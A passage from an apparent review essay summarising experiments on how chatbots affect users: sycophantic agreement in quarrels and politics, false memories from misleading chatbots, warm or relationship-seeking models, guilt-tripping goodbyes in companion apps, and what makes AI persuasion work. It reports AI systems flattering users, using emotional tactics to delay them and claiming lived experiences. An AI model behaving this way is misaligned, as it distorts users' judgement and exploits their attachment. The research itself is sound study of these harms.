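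The scripted chatbot and the form produced similar results, so talking to a chatbot was probably not enough to cause the extra errors. The agreeing chatbot's feedback is a better explanation. But the chatbot confirmed the false detail, elaborated on it and praised the witness all at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from confidence and how much from flattery.

In a later MIT experiment, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) removed the leading questions and had a chatbot slip false details into a discussion. They tested 180 people on their memory of an article. A misleading summary gave people false memories, and a conversation with a misleading chatbot gave them significantly more. Both also made people less confident about what they remembered correctly. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation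 by injecting slight misinformation* notes that the researchers tested memory immediately and that the article had no personal importance to the readers. People may be harder to mislead about events in their own lives.

### Planted errors and natural ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers arranged the errors. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 argue for the wrong verdict, Jones and colleagues told GPT-4.5 which side to take, and both MIT memory studies used false details the researchers had planned. In the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Marcoccia and colleagues, the models made the mistakes on their own, although Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions they expected the model to get wrong.

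Researchers can plant errors to measure how a false answer affects readers, because readers see the same words whether an error is deliberate or accidental. This method doesn't measure how often people encounter false answers, and planted errors may be more convincing than natural ones. Danry and colleagues, for example, generated several explanations for each headline and kept the most relevant and least repetitive, whereas an ordinary chatbot's user gets whatever it produces first.

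Another difference is that researchers usually assign confident wording without regard to whether an answer is true. If real chatbots sounded less sure when they were wrong, their errors would do less damage than the ones researchers plant. Rathi and colleagues' results suggest this protection is weak. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used emphatic wording, and the two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful.

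Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in most everyday use. People may become suspicious of a chatbot that fails repeatedly, at least if they find out about the failures. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time gives its users good reason to stop checking, and they might then resist its occasional errors less. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people give up "I don't know" as readily when the AI is usually right.

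## Experiments on agreement and flattery

The experiments on confident wording mostly used questions with a right answer, so researchers could count the mistakes that people accepted. But many questions people ask chatbots have no right answer to check against. If someone asks whether it was selfish to skip a friend's wedding, a chatbot that takes their side may talk them out of apologizing without saying anything they could look up and find false. Cheng and colleagues, who had counted how often chatbots side with users, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how this affects users.

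### Three experiments on quarrels

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants didn't know the readers' verdict. Each read one reply that either endorsed their imagined behaviour or criticised it, as the Reddit readers had. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were "in the right" and how willing they were to make amends, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour.

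In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of what the user had done. The table compares ratings after agreement with ratings after criticism.

| Experiment | People | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to make amends |
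|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, replies in two tones | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on the scale starting at 1. If the seven-point scale had run from 0 to 6, the 62% would have been about 89%. The figures imply that, in the live chat, people rated themselves about 5.2 for being in the right after the chatbot agreed with them and 4.2 after it criticized them. Their willingness to make amends was about 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after criticism. So even people the chatbot agreed with were, on average, slightly above the middle of the scale for making amends.

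These ratings are intentions that people stated straight after a single exchange. Nobody checked whether participants actually apologised or whether the effect lasted. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from letters that participants wrote to the other person, in which they apologised or admitted fault 75% of the time after criticism and 50% after agreement. This analysis was exploratory, and writing a letter for a study is much easier than making a real apology.

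The agreeing replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see things. That may be part of the explanation, since a user thinking only about their own side will find fewer reasons to apologise.

### Tone and the AI label

In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote half of the replies in a warm, human-like style, with emotion and informal language, and half in a neutral, machine-like style. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whether the reply agreed with them or criticised them.

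In the second experiment, an AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the same words as higher in quality. But agreement from the supposed AI affected their judgement of the quarrel about as much as agreement from the supposed human.

The first null result suggests that the content of the reply, rather than its style, caused the effect. A company therefore can't solve the problem by making its chatbot sound drier, because a cool, formal reply can still endorse what the user did. The result also means that a chatbot can be kind to someone while telling them they were wrong. The training experiment in which warmer models made more errors doesn't contradict this, because training for a warm style changed what the models said. Cheng and colleagues kept the verdict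 fixed and changed only the style.

Neither null result rules out a small effect. Each experiment had four groups of about 200 people, so it could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point. The label was also a very weak warning, because "An AI wrote this" doesn't tell people that the AI agrees with nearly everybody. That knowledge protected the informed user in the mathematical model of vaccine beliefs.

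Many participants described the agreeing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who saw their adviser as more objective were more strongly affected. The researchers measured this impression but didn't assign it, so some people may have called the reply objective because it had already convinced them. The result therefore doesn't show that a reputation for neutrality makes flattery more dangerous.

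### What to compare flattery with

All the differences in the table are between agreement and disapproval, so they can't show how much agreement made people more self-righteous and how much criticism made them more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, including Cheng, did build a neutral chatbot for a later paper, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). A model drafted each reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step deleted any remaining approval. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either this chatbot or an agreeing one. After a single conversation, the agreeing chatbot's users were no more inclined to blame the other person than the neutral chatbot's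 users, and no worse at taking that person's perspective.

This suggests that criticism accounts for part of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people can feel they are in the right without blaming someone else. The neutral chatbot's users may also have felt supported, although people in another of the team's studies found the agreeing version clearly more validating.

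John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann made a third comparison, with no chatbot, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Their experiment covered 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Each person made ten of the decisions, first saying which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their final choice.

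The ordinary chatbot flattered people. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat (a standard deviation measures how widely people's choices normally spread). The extra-sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and much of this narrowing disappeared, but its users ended up no further apart than people who had no chat. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

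This is probably because the chatbot supplied information along with its flattery. People's choices converged more when it stated more facts and gave more opposing arguments. Convergence isn't always an improvement, since two people with different values may have good reason to divide money differently. But on tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were also somewhat more accurate.

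These results and those on quarrels may both be right. A chatbot has a lot of information about the stock market that its user lacks, but in a quarrel it has only one side's account. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel. Flattery made the advice worse in both settings, and it probably does more damage when the chatbot has less useful information to offer.

### Political opinions

Political arguments fall between the two, because people care about being right and there are facts to discuss. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first experiment, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to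 validate participants' views, told another to question those views, and gave a third no instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Short conversations with chatbots that agreed with people made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that questioned them had the opposite effect. People considered the agreeing chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

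The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which an agreeing chatbot normally combines. Some versions gave one-sided facts, and others validated or disagreed without giving any facts. The one-sided facts contributed most to making attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation contributed most to enjoyment of the conversation. Removing the validation might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant but not much less misleading if it still chose facts to suit the user. The bot in the vaccine model that reported only true items could mislead users in the same way.

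The effect of uninstructed chatbots is less clear. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of these experiments, the standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and the instructed ones changed them only sometimes. But in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the uninstructed chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses. Developers may have trained their models to give both sides of well-known political disputes, but they are unlikely to have done so for guesses about the number sequence 2-4-6.

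Rathje and colleagues also found that agreeing chatbots increased people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues tested for a similar effect over three weeks of conversations about personal problems and found no significant increase compared with a neutral chatbot. The studies differ in topic, length and what they compared, so it is hard to tell whether the effect fades or was partly due to the comparison.

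### Students with a mistaken idea

Agreement can also harm people who start solving a problem in the wrong place. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 undergraduates who had learned the basics of machine learning tried to repair two faulty programs, each with four planted errors, in 10 to 15 minutes per program. Each student used an agreeing chatbot for help with one program and a more corrective one for the other.

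The researchers scored each repaired program on how well it sorted new data, using the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy in such tasks. The improvement was

(student's score − faulty program's score) / (fully repaired program's score − faulty program's score).

Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeing one. The 5% was not reliably different from zero. Students brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, but what they relied on differed. Overreliance made up 47% of the interactions with the agreeing chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one.

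One student asked the agreeing chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, and the chatbot gave the student code to fix it. The student thought this meant they were on the right track and spent several more turns trying to get the irrelevant code to run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," the student said afterwards.

Seventeen of the 24 students didn't notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. They rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and some blamed the difference in results on their own poor questions. People who used chatbots often were less affected by the agreeing version. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more. Experience may teach people to discount agreement, though both findings are only correlations.

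The study had only 24 participants, and their results varied enormously. The comparison also favoured the corrective chatbot. Before either version replied, another model that had seen the solutions identified the student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot, which is help an ordinary chatbot doesn't have. Bo and colleagues also encouraged the students to start from their own hypotheses, because in trial runs the two chatbots had behaved alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", which give a chatbot less to agree with.

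### The preference loop

Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. They also trusted the agreeing chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. These preferences give companies less reason to remove flattery, even if it makes people's decisions worse.

A preference like this can make later versions of a chatbot more flattering if the company trains on users' ratings, as may have happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update. Even if the preference doesn't affect training, a company that tests two finished versions and keeps the one people come back to may choose the more flattering one, which users then rate in the next round.

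Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. When asked which one they wanted to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

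The loop can persist even without a preference for flattery. The students in the programming study liked both chatbots equally, so a developer relying on their ratings would have had no reason to pick the one that helped them.

The evidence that the loop keeps increasing flattery is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People were also slightly less keen to use it again, although that difference could be due to chance. The economists then sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. They suggest that people may already be getting about as much validation as they want.

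This fits with the other experiments, because people can prefer agreement to disapproval without wanting ever more agreement. The loop may make chatbots more flattering only up to a certain level. That would be better than flattery that keeps increasing, but the level people find most pleasant could still be higher than is good for them.

### When someone needs support

Some of this approval may be justified, because some people who ask whether they were wrong were not wrong, and some are already too hard on themselves. Someone who refuses to lend more money to a brother who never repays it, for example, may not owe him an apology. In the imagined quarrels, the researchers had a verdict from Reddit readers. In the live chats nobody knew who was right, so a one-point rise in feeling "in the right" may have been a mistake for one person and a fair correction for another.

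Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. He argued that online comments and expert answers may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where humans also flatter (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). He added that reducing sycophancy might make chatbots seem less empathetic and less usable, and that balancing support with disagreement remains an open problem.

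Cheng and colleagues replied in the same issue with *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*. They agreed that no single human baseline is perfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. They defended comparing AI with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, on the grounds that people often see AI as an impartial source. They wrote that it is an open question whether friends would have agreed with the user more or less than strangers did.

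The exchange is mainly about how much more chatbots flatter than people do. It affects the experiments less, because they compared one reply with another. But comparing the replies with a friend's would also be useful, because many users would otherwise turn to a friend, who can be sympathetic and also knows the other person in the quarrel.

In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, users of an agreeing chatbot reported more emotional support, validation and certainty about what to do than users of a neutral one, but no more useful information. When the team followed people for three weeks, those with the agreeing chatbot felt better after each conversation. But they didn't become more open to being wrong or feel better understood by other people, and they ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a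 seven-point scale).

A reply can also be supportive without endorsing the user. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, replies that were warm but critical left people about as willing to make amends as cold, critical ones did. However, warmth didn't significantly improve people's ratings of a reply's quality or their willingness to return. A company that switched from flattery to kind disagreement might therefore still see its ratings fall.

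The right comparison depends on the decision it will inform. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot needs to know how people fare without one. A developer choosing between two versions needs a comparison with the best reply it could realistically train the model to give, which would sometimes agree with the user. To build that comparison, researchers could use a set of quarrels in which independent judges had found the user right in half and wrong in the rest, then check whether each chatbot moved people towards the judges' verdicts. They could also vary the amount of flattery, as a group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy is now doing, instead of comparing only approval and disapproval.

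## Experiments on warm tone and closeness

Cheng and colleagues changed only the tone of replies about quarrels and found that warmth made no significant difference to how people judged their own behaviour. But each participant read only one reply, which contained few facts to check.

Warmth could have harmed the man on warfarin in three ways. Training the chatbot to sound kind may have made it more likely to get the answer wrong, as it did with the models Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned. Its sympathy may have made him less inclined to check with a pharmacist. Or its comfort may have brought him back every night until he needed the chatbot and saw less of other people.

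The evidence for the loss of accuracy comes from tests on models. Experiments on people usually keep the facts in a reply the same or don't score them, so they mainly help show whether people check the replies and come to depend on the AI.

### Checking a friendly answer

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) directly tested whether people check a chatbot's answers. The study gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. About half the participants saw a neutral version. The others saw the same answers rewritten to open with "Amazing question!" and include emojis, emotional words and a friendly offer to keep talking. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI,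 and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

The warm tone made no detectable difference to whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking was mostly a personal habit, since 82 participants opened an ordinary website for every question and 63 never did. But people agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong. The estimated effect was 0.72 on a logarithmic scale, which roughly doubles the odds of agreement (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one.

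I wouldn't put much weight on that result yet. It came from one of many tests and only narrowly passed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.03). The estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66, and just missed the threshold, so warmth may increase agreement in general, not just agreement with mistakes. People's accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong also didn't fall detectably. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The participants had also agreed to let researchers track their browsing, which most people who opened the survey had not, and being tracked may have led them to check more than usual.

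The same three researchers got a different result when they measured persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in Britain read about an imaginary city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but some versions added greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job or hobbies.

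The plain version, with a neutral tone and no personal analogies, was the most persuasive. The warm version without analogies lowered people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the plain version did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The version with both warmth and analogies was about as persuasive as the plain one. The differences between versions did not detectably change what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

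The warm assistant wasn't more persuasive, though it should have been if friendliness lowered people's guard. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent, but they didn't test either explanation. The city was also imaginary, so participants had nothing at stake.

Both experiments compared a fairly warm chatbot with a warmer one. Participants rated even the "neutral" versions above the midpoint of a seven-point warmth scale, at 4.78 and 4.49. In both experiments, warmth mostly meant cheerfulness, such as saying "Amazing question!" Sympathy, such as telling a frightened person you are sorry they are hurting, might affect how much people check. These experiments provide no evidence that a warm tone makes people check less, and only tentative evidence that it makes them accept more errors.

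### When praise backfires

Warmth and agreement often come together in real chatbots, and people may react to the combination differently from either one alone. Sun and Wang (2025) varied the two independently in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, for about six minutes on average. The chatbot's tone was either complimentary or neutral, and it either moved to the user's opinion and argued for it or kept presenting both benefits and risks. Afterwards, participants rated how authentic the chatbot had seemed, from 1 to 7.

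| | Moved to the user's opinion | Kept to both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary tone | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Praise made the chatbot seem more authentic if it kept presenting both sides, and less authentic if it also agreed with the user. One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Another, who had talked to the neutral, agreeing version, thought it agreed because "I was making good points".

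Trust followed the same pattern. A complimentary tone increased the feeling of human contact from 3.56 to 4.10, and people who felt more contact trusted the chatbot more. But when the complimentary chatbot also adopted the user's view, it seemed less authentic, and people who found it less authentic trusted it less. So warmth seems to raise trust when the chatbot keeps its own position and to lower it when the warmth looks like part of an effort to please.

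These effects on trust are indirect. Sun and Wang assigned the tone and the stance but could not assign a feeling of authenticity, so the link from that feeling to trust is a correlation. The difference in tone was also hard to notice, as participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral one 4.81. Opinions about self-driving cars didn't change overall.

The finding about neutral agreement is still worrying because users may discount gushing flattery but see a chatbot as impartial if it agrees in a dry, professional voice. If a company responded to complaints about flattery by removing only the compliments, it might make the remaining agreement more convincing.

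### Four weeks of daily conversation

Finding out whether people come to need a chatbot takes more than a few minutes of use. The first large trial over several weeks was *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a neutral voice, and some talked to a more engaging, expressive voice. The researchers also assigned participants to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

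Neither the voice nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. The lack of a significant effect isn't conclusive either, because the three modes and three kinds of conversation make nine groups of about 109 people, too few to detect a small difference reliably.

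Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran a larger trial with finer control over the chatbot. The team came mainly from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B that goes with seeking a relationship. A model showing this pattern jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have lived through things and acts as though it is invested in the user. The researchers then changed the model's activity while it was writing:

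new activity = ordinary activity + λ × pattern.

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it seek a relationship, and a negative λ makes it formal and distant. The researchers made five versions, with λ from −1 to 1, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to them. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the distant ones.

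| Outcome (scale of 0 to 100) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it between conversations | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

On average, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over the month but became more attached to them. In the first session, they found these versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. They also felt less understood as the month went on. Yet they felt sadder when conversations ended, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot.

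Kirk and colleagues also looked for this pattern in individuals and found that 23% of participants increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one, one more will show the pattern. For people who also discuss personal matters, the figure is one in 11. These people had reported a bit more sadness and a bit less enjoyment each week, but they weren't clinically addicted. The one-in-23 estimate is based on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.025).

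A smaller trial makes addiction look less likely. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion.

The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on health. After four weeks, the difference in emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This null result is much more informative than the ChatGPT trial's because it rules out all but a very small average effect. The difference in social health (loneliness and social connections) was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the relationship-seeking versions and could easily be due to chance. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra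 time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but those with relationship-seeking versions were not significantly more likely to do so on average than those with distant ones.

Engagement and attachment were both highest at a moderately warm setting, about λ = 0.5, and the most relationship-seeking version put some people off. When the researchers scored 100 released models on the same scale, the median model from 2025 came out at about 0.28, more than halfway from the neutral setting to the one that produced the most attachment. Models had been moving in that direction since 2023.

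The trial changed at least one belief that nobody had argued for. People who used a relationship-seeking version ended up 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect on this belief.

The differences in the table are larger than a company would see from making a normal chatbot slightly friendlier, because each comparison uses a chatbot that the researchers made colder than normal. The researchers also changed more than the warmth of the wording. A chatbot's claim to have lived through something is false as well as friendly, and such claims may have caused some of the attachment.

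### Loneliness and time spent with chatbots

The trial by Kirk and colleagues mainly compared one kind of chatbot with another, so it would have missed any effect that all chatbots share. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, compared talking to a chatbot with ordinary life. They asked half of a group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while the other half carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

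The people who talked to a chatbot became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the others, and ate more dinners alone, though they rated the conversations as pleasant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, leaving people less inclined to call somebody or go out. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment varied whether people had personal conversations, not how the chatbot spoke to them.

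Kirk and colleagues' results don't fit easily with this. People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as a second group of 1,506 people who talked to it only once. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-off and month-long studies. The French participants also chose their own tools and may have talked for much longer than ten minutes.

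Chatbots may increase loneliness even among people who use them mainly for practical tasks. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty assistants. Of the participants, 84.4% used assistants most often to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

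Going without AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with going without it for one day. The two-week group also met more people in person, with no detectable change in how long they worked. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot.

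The effect is small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI, so some may have expected to feel more sociable. But if the result holds up, it provides another explanation for why chatbot users might become lonelier. Making chatbots less warm wouldn't fix this, because even a chatbot that explains a spreadsheet in a dry tone removes a reason to ask a coworker.

Surveys that follow people for longer don't settle whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. Greater use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness at a later survey, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use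 didn't predict feeling less connected. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and links sustained companionship with a chatbot to less contact with people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots comfort people, at least for a while. In five experiments reported by the Stanford Social Innovation Review, lonely adults felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. This helped about as much as talking to a person, while YouTube, video games and social media did little. An ordinary AI assistant helped only slightly, which suggests that a companion's manner affects how people feel straight afterwards.

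The comfort people get from a chatbot may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that both the chatbot and the fellow student improved people's mood straight after a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found a brief lift in mood that shrank over the month.

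The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot trained on therapy conversations their team had written. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved more on all three kinds of symptoms. They also rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

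A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people on it get no attention and know they are missing out. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, which users of ordinary chatbots can't count on. The trial still shows that closeness to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself. Someone who returns to Therabot every day because it helps with their depression may depend on it much as a patient depends on a weekly appointment. Dependence becomes concerning when people keep returning without getting better, which is closer to what Kirk and colleagues found.

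Overall, the human data suggest that a relationship-seeking chatbot makes people want it more. They don't show that its manner, rather than time spent with it, makes people lonelier or less healthy.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps, which offer a character to befriend or date, have a commercial reason to keep people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when users try to leave. Nearly a quarter of users of three apps said they were leaving, as they would to a friend. The researchers then said goodbye to the characters in six popular apps and examined the replies.

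Nearly half of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty, suggesting that they were leaving too soon, or hinting at something they would miss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* adds that some characters described physically holding the user back. Five of the six apps used such tactics. When the researchers tested these tactics on a general sample of adults, engagement with the chatbot increased significantly.

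This is a borderline case of unintentional manipulation because the same sentence could have several causes. A company may have written the character to be clingy. It may have rewarded the model during training for how long people stay, in which case the model could have learned to use guilt without anyone asking for it. Or the model may be imitating people, who often say "Leaving already?" to each other and write many lonely characters in fiction. An audit of replies can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't cover how the chatbot was designed or trained.

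The companies could quite easily find out why their companions use guilt appeals when users say goodbye. If the underlying model produces these appeals when it plays a companion without the app's own instructions or training, imitation is enough to explain them. If they appear only after training for longer sessions, the reward is the likely cause. If they disappear when the company rewrites the character's instructions, the design was at least partly responsible. De Freitas and colleagues found no such tactics in Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, so companion apps don't have to use them.

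## Persuasion trials: which part of a message changes minds

In these trials, researchers told a model to change people's minds. The results show which persuasive techniques work, but not how often chatbots use them unasked. They still help explain unintended influence, because ordinary chatbots use some of the same techniques without being told to. Techniques that chatbots use only when instructed are much less relevant to unintended influence.

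### Facts, personal details and model size

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trial. In it, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, presenting facts and evidence, or simply being as persuasive as possible. The persuasive effect, measured as the difference in final opinion from a control group that had no such conversation, averaged 9.4 points.

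| What the researchers compared | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 with GPT-4o from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Sending the most promising of at least 12 draft replies with sending an ordinary one (Llama models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence with telling it only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A model trained with ten times the computing power with a smaller one | 1.6 |
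| A model that had information about the participant with one that didn't | 0.4 |

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Strategies that produced more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Telling the model to appeal to moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Personalisation made the least difference, although some versions of the model knew the participant's age, gender, politics and reasons for their opinion.

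That last figure is weaker evidence than the table. The researchers randomly assigned the strategy but not the number of claims, and a model told to present evidence may also write longer replies or sound more expert. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also very imprecise (0.77, with a plausible range from 0.09 to 0.99) because it is based on only eight strategies. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared models and training methods, which makes coincidence less likely.

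The models were also more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring added much to a single generic message. The two studies' results therefore agree on personal details but differ on conversation. The larger trial, which found a benefit from conversation, was better able to detect a difference.

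Persuasiveness still varies between newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. They found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

### More claims and more errors

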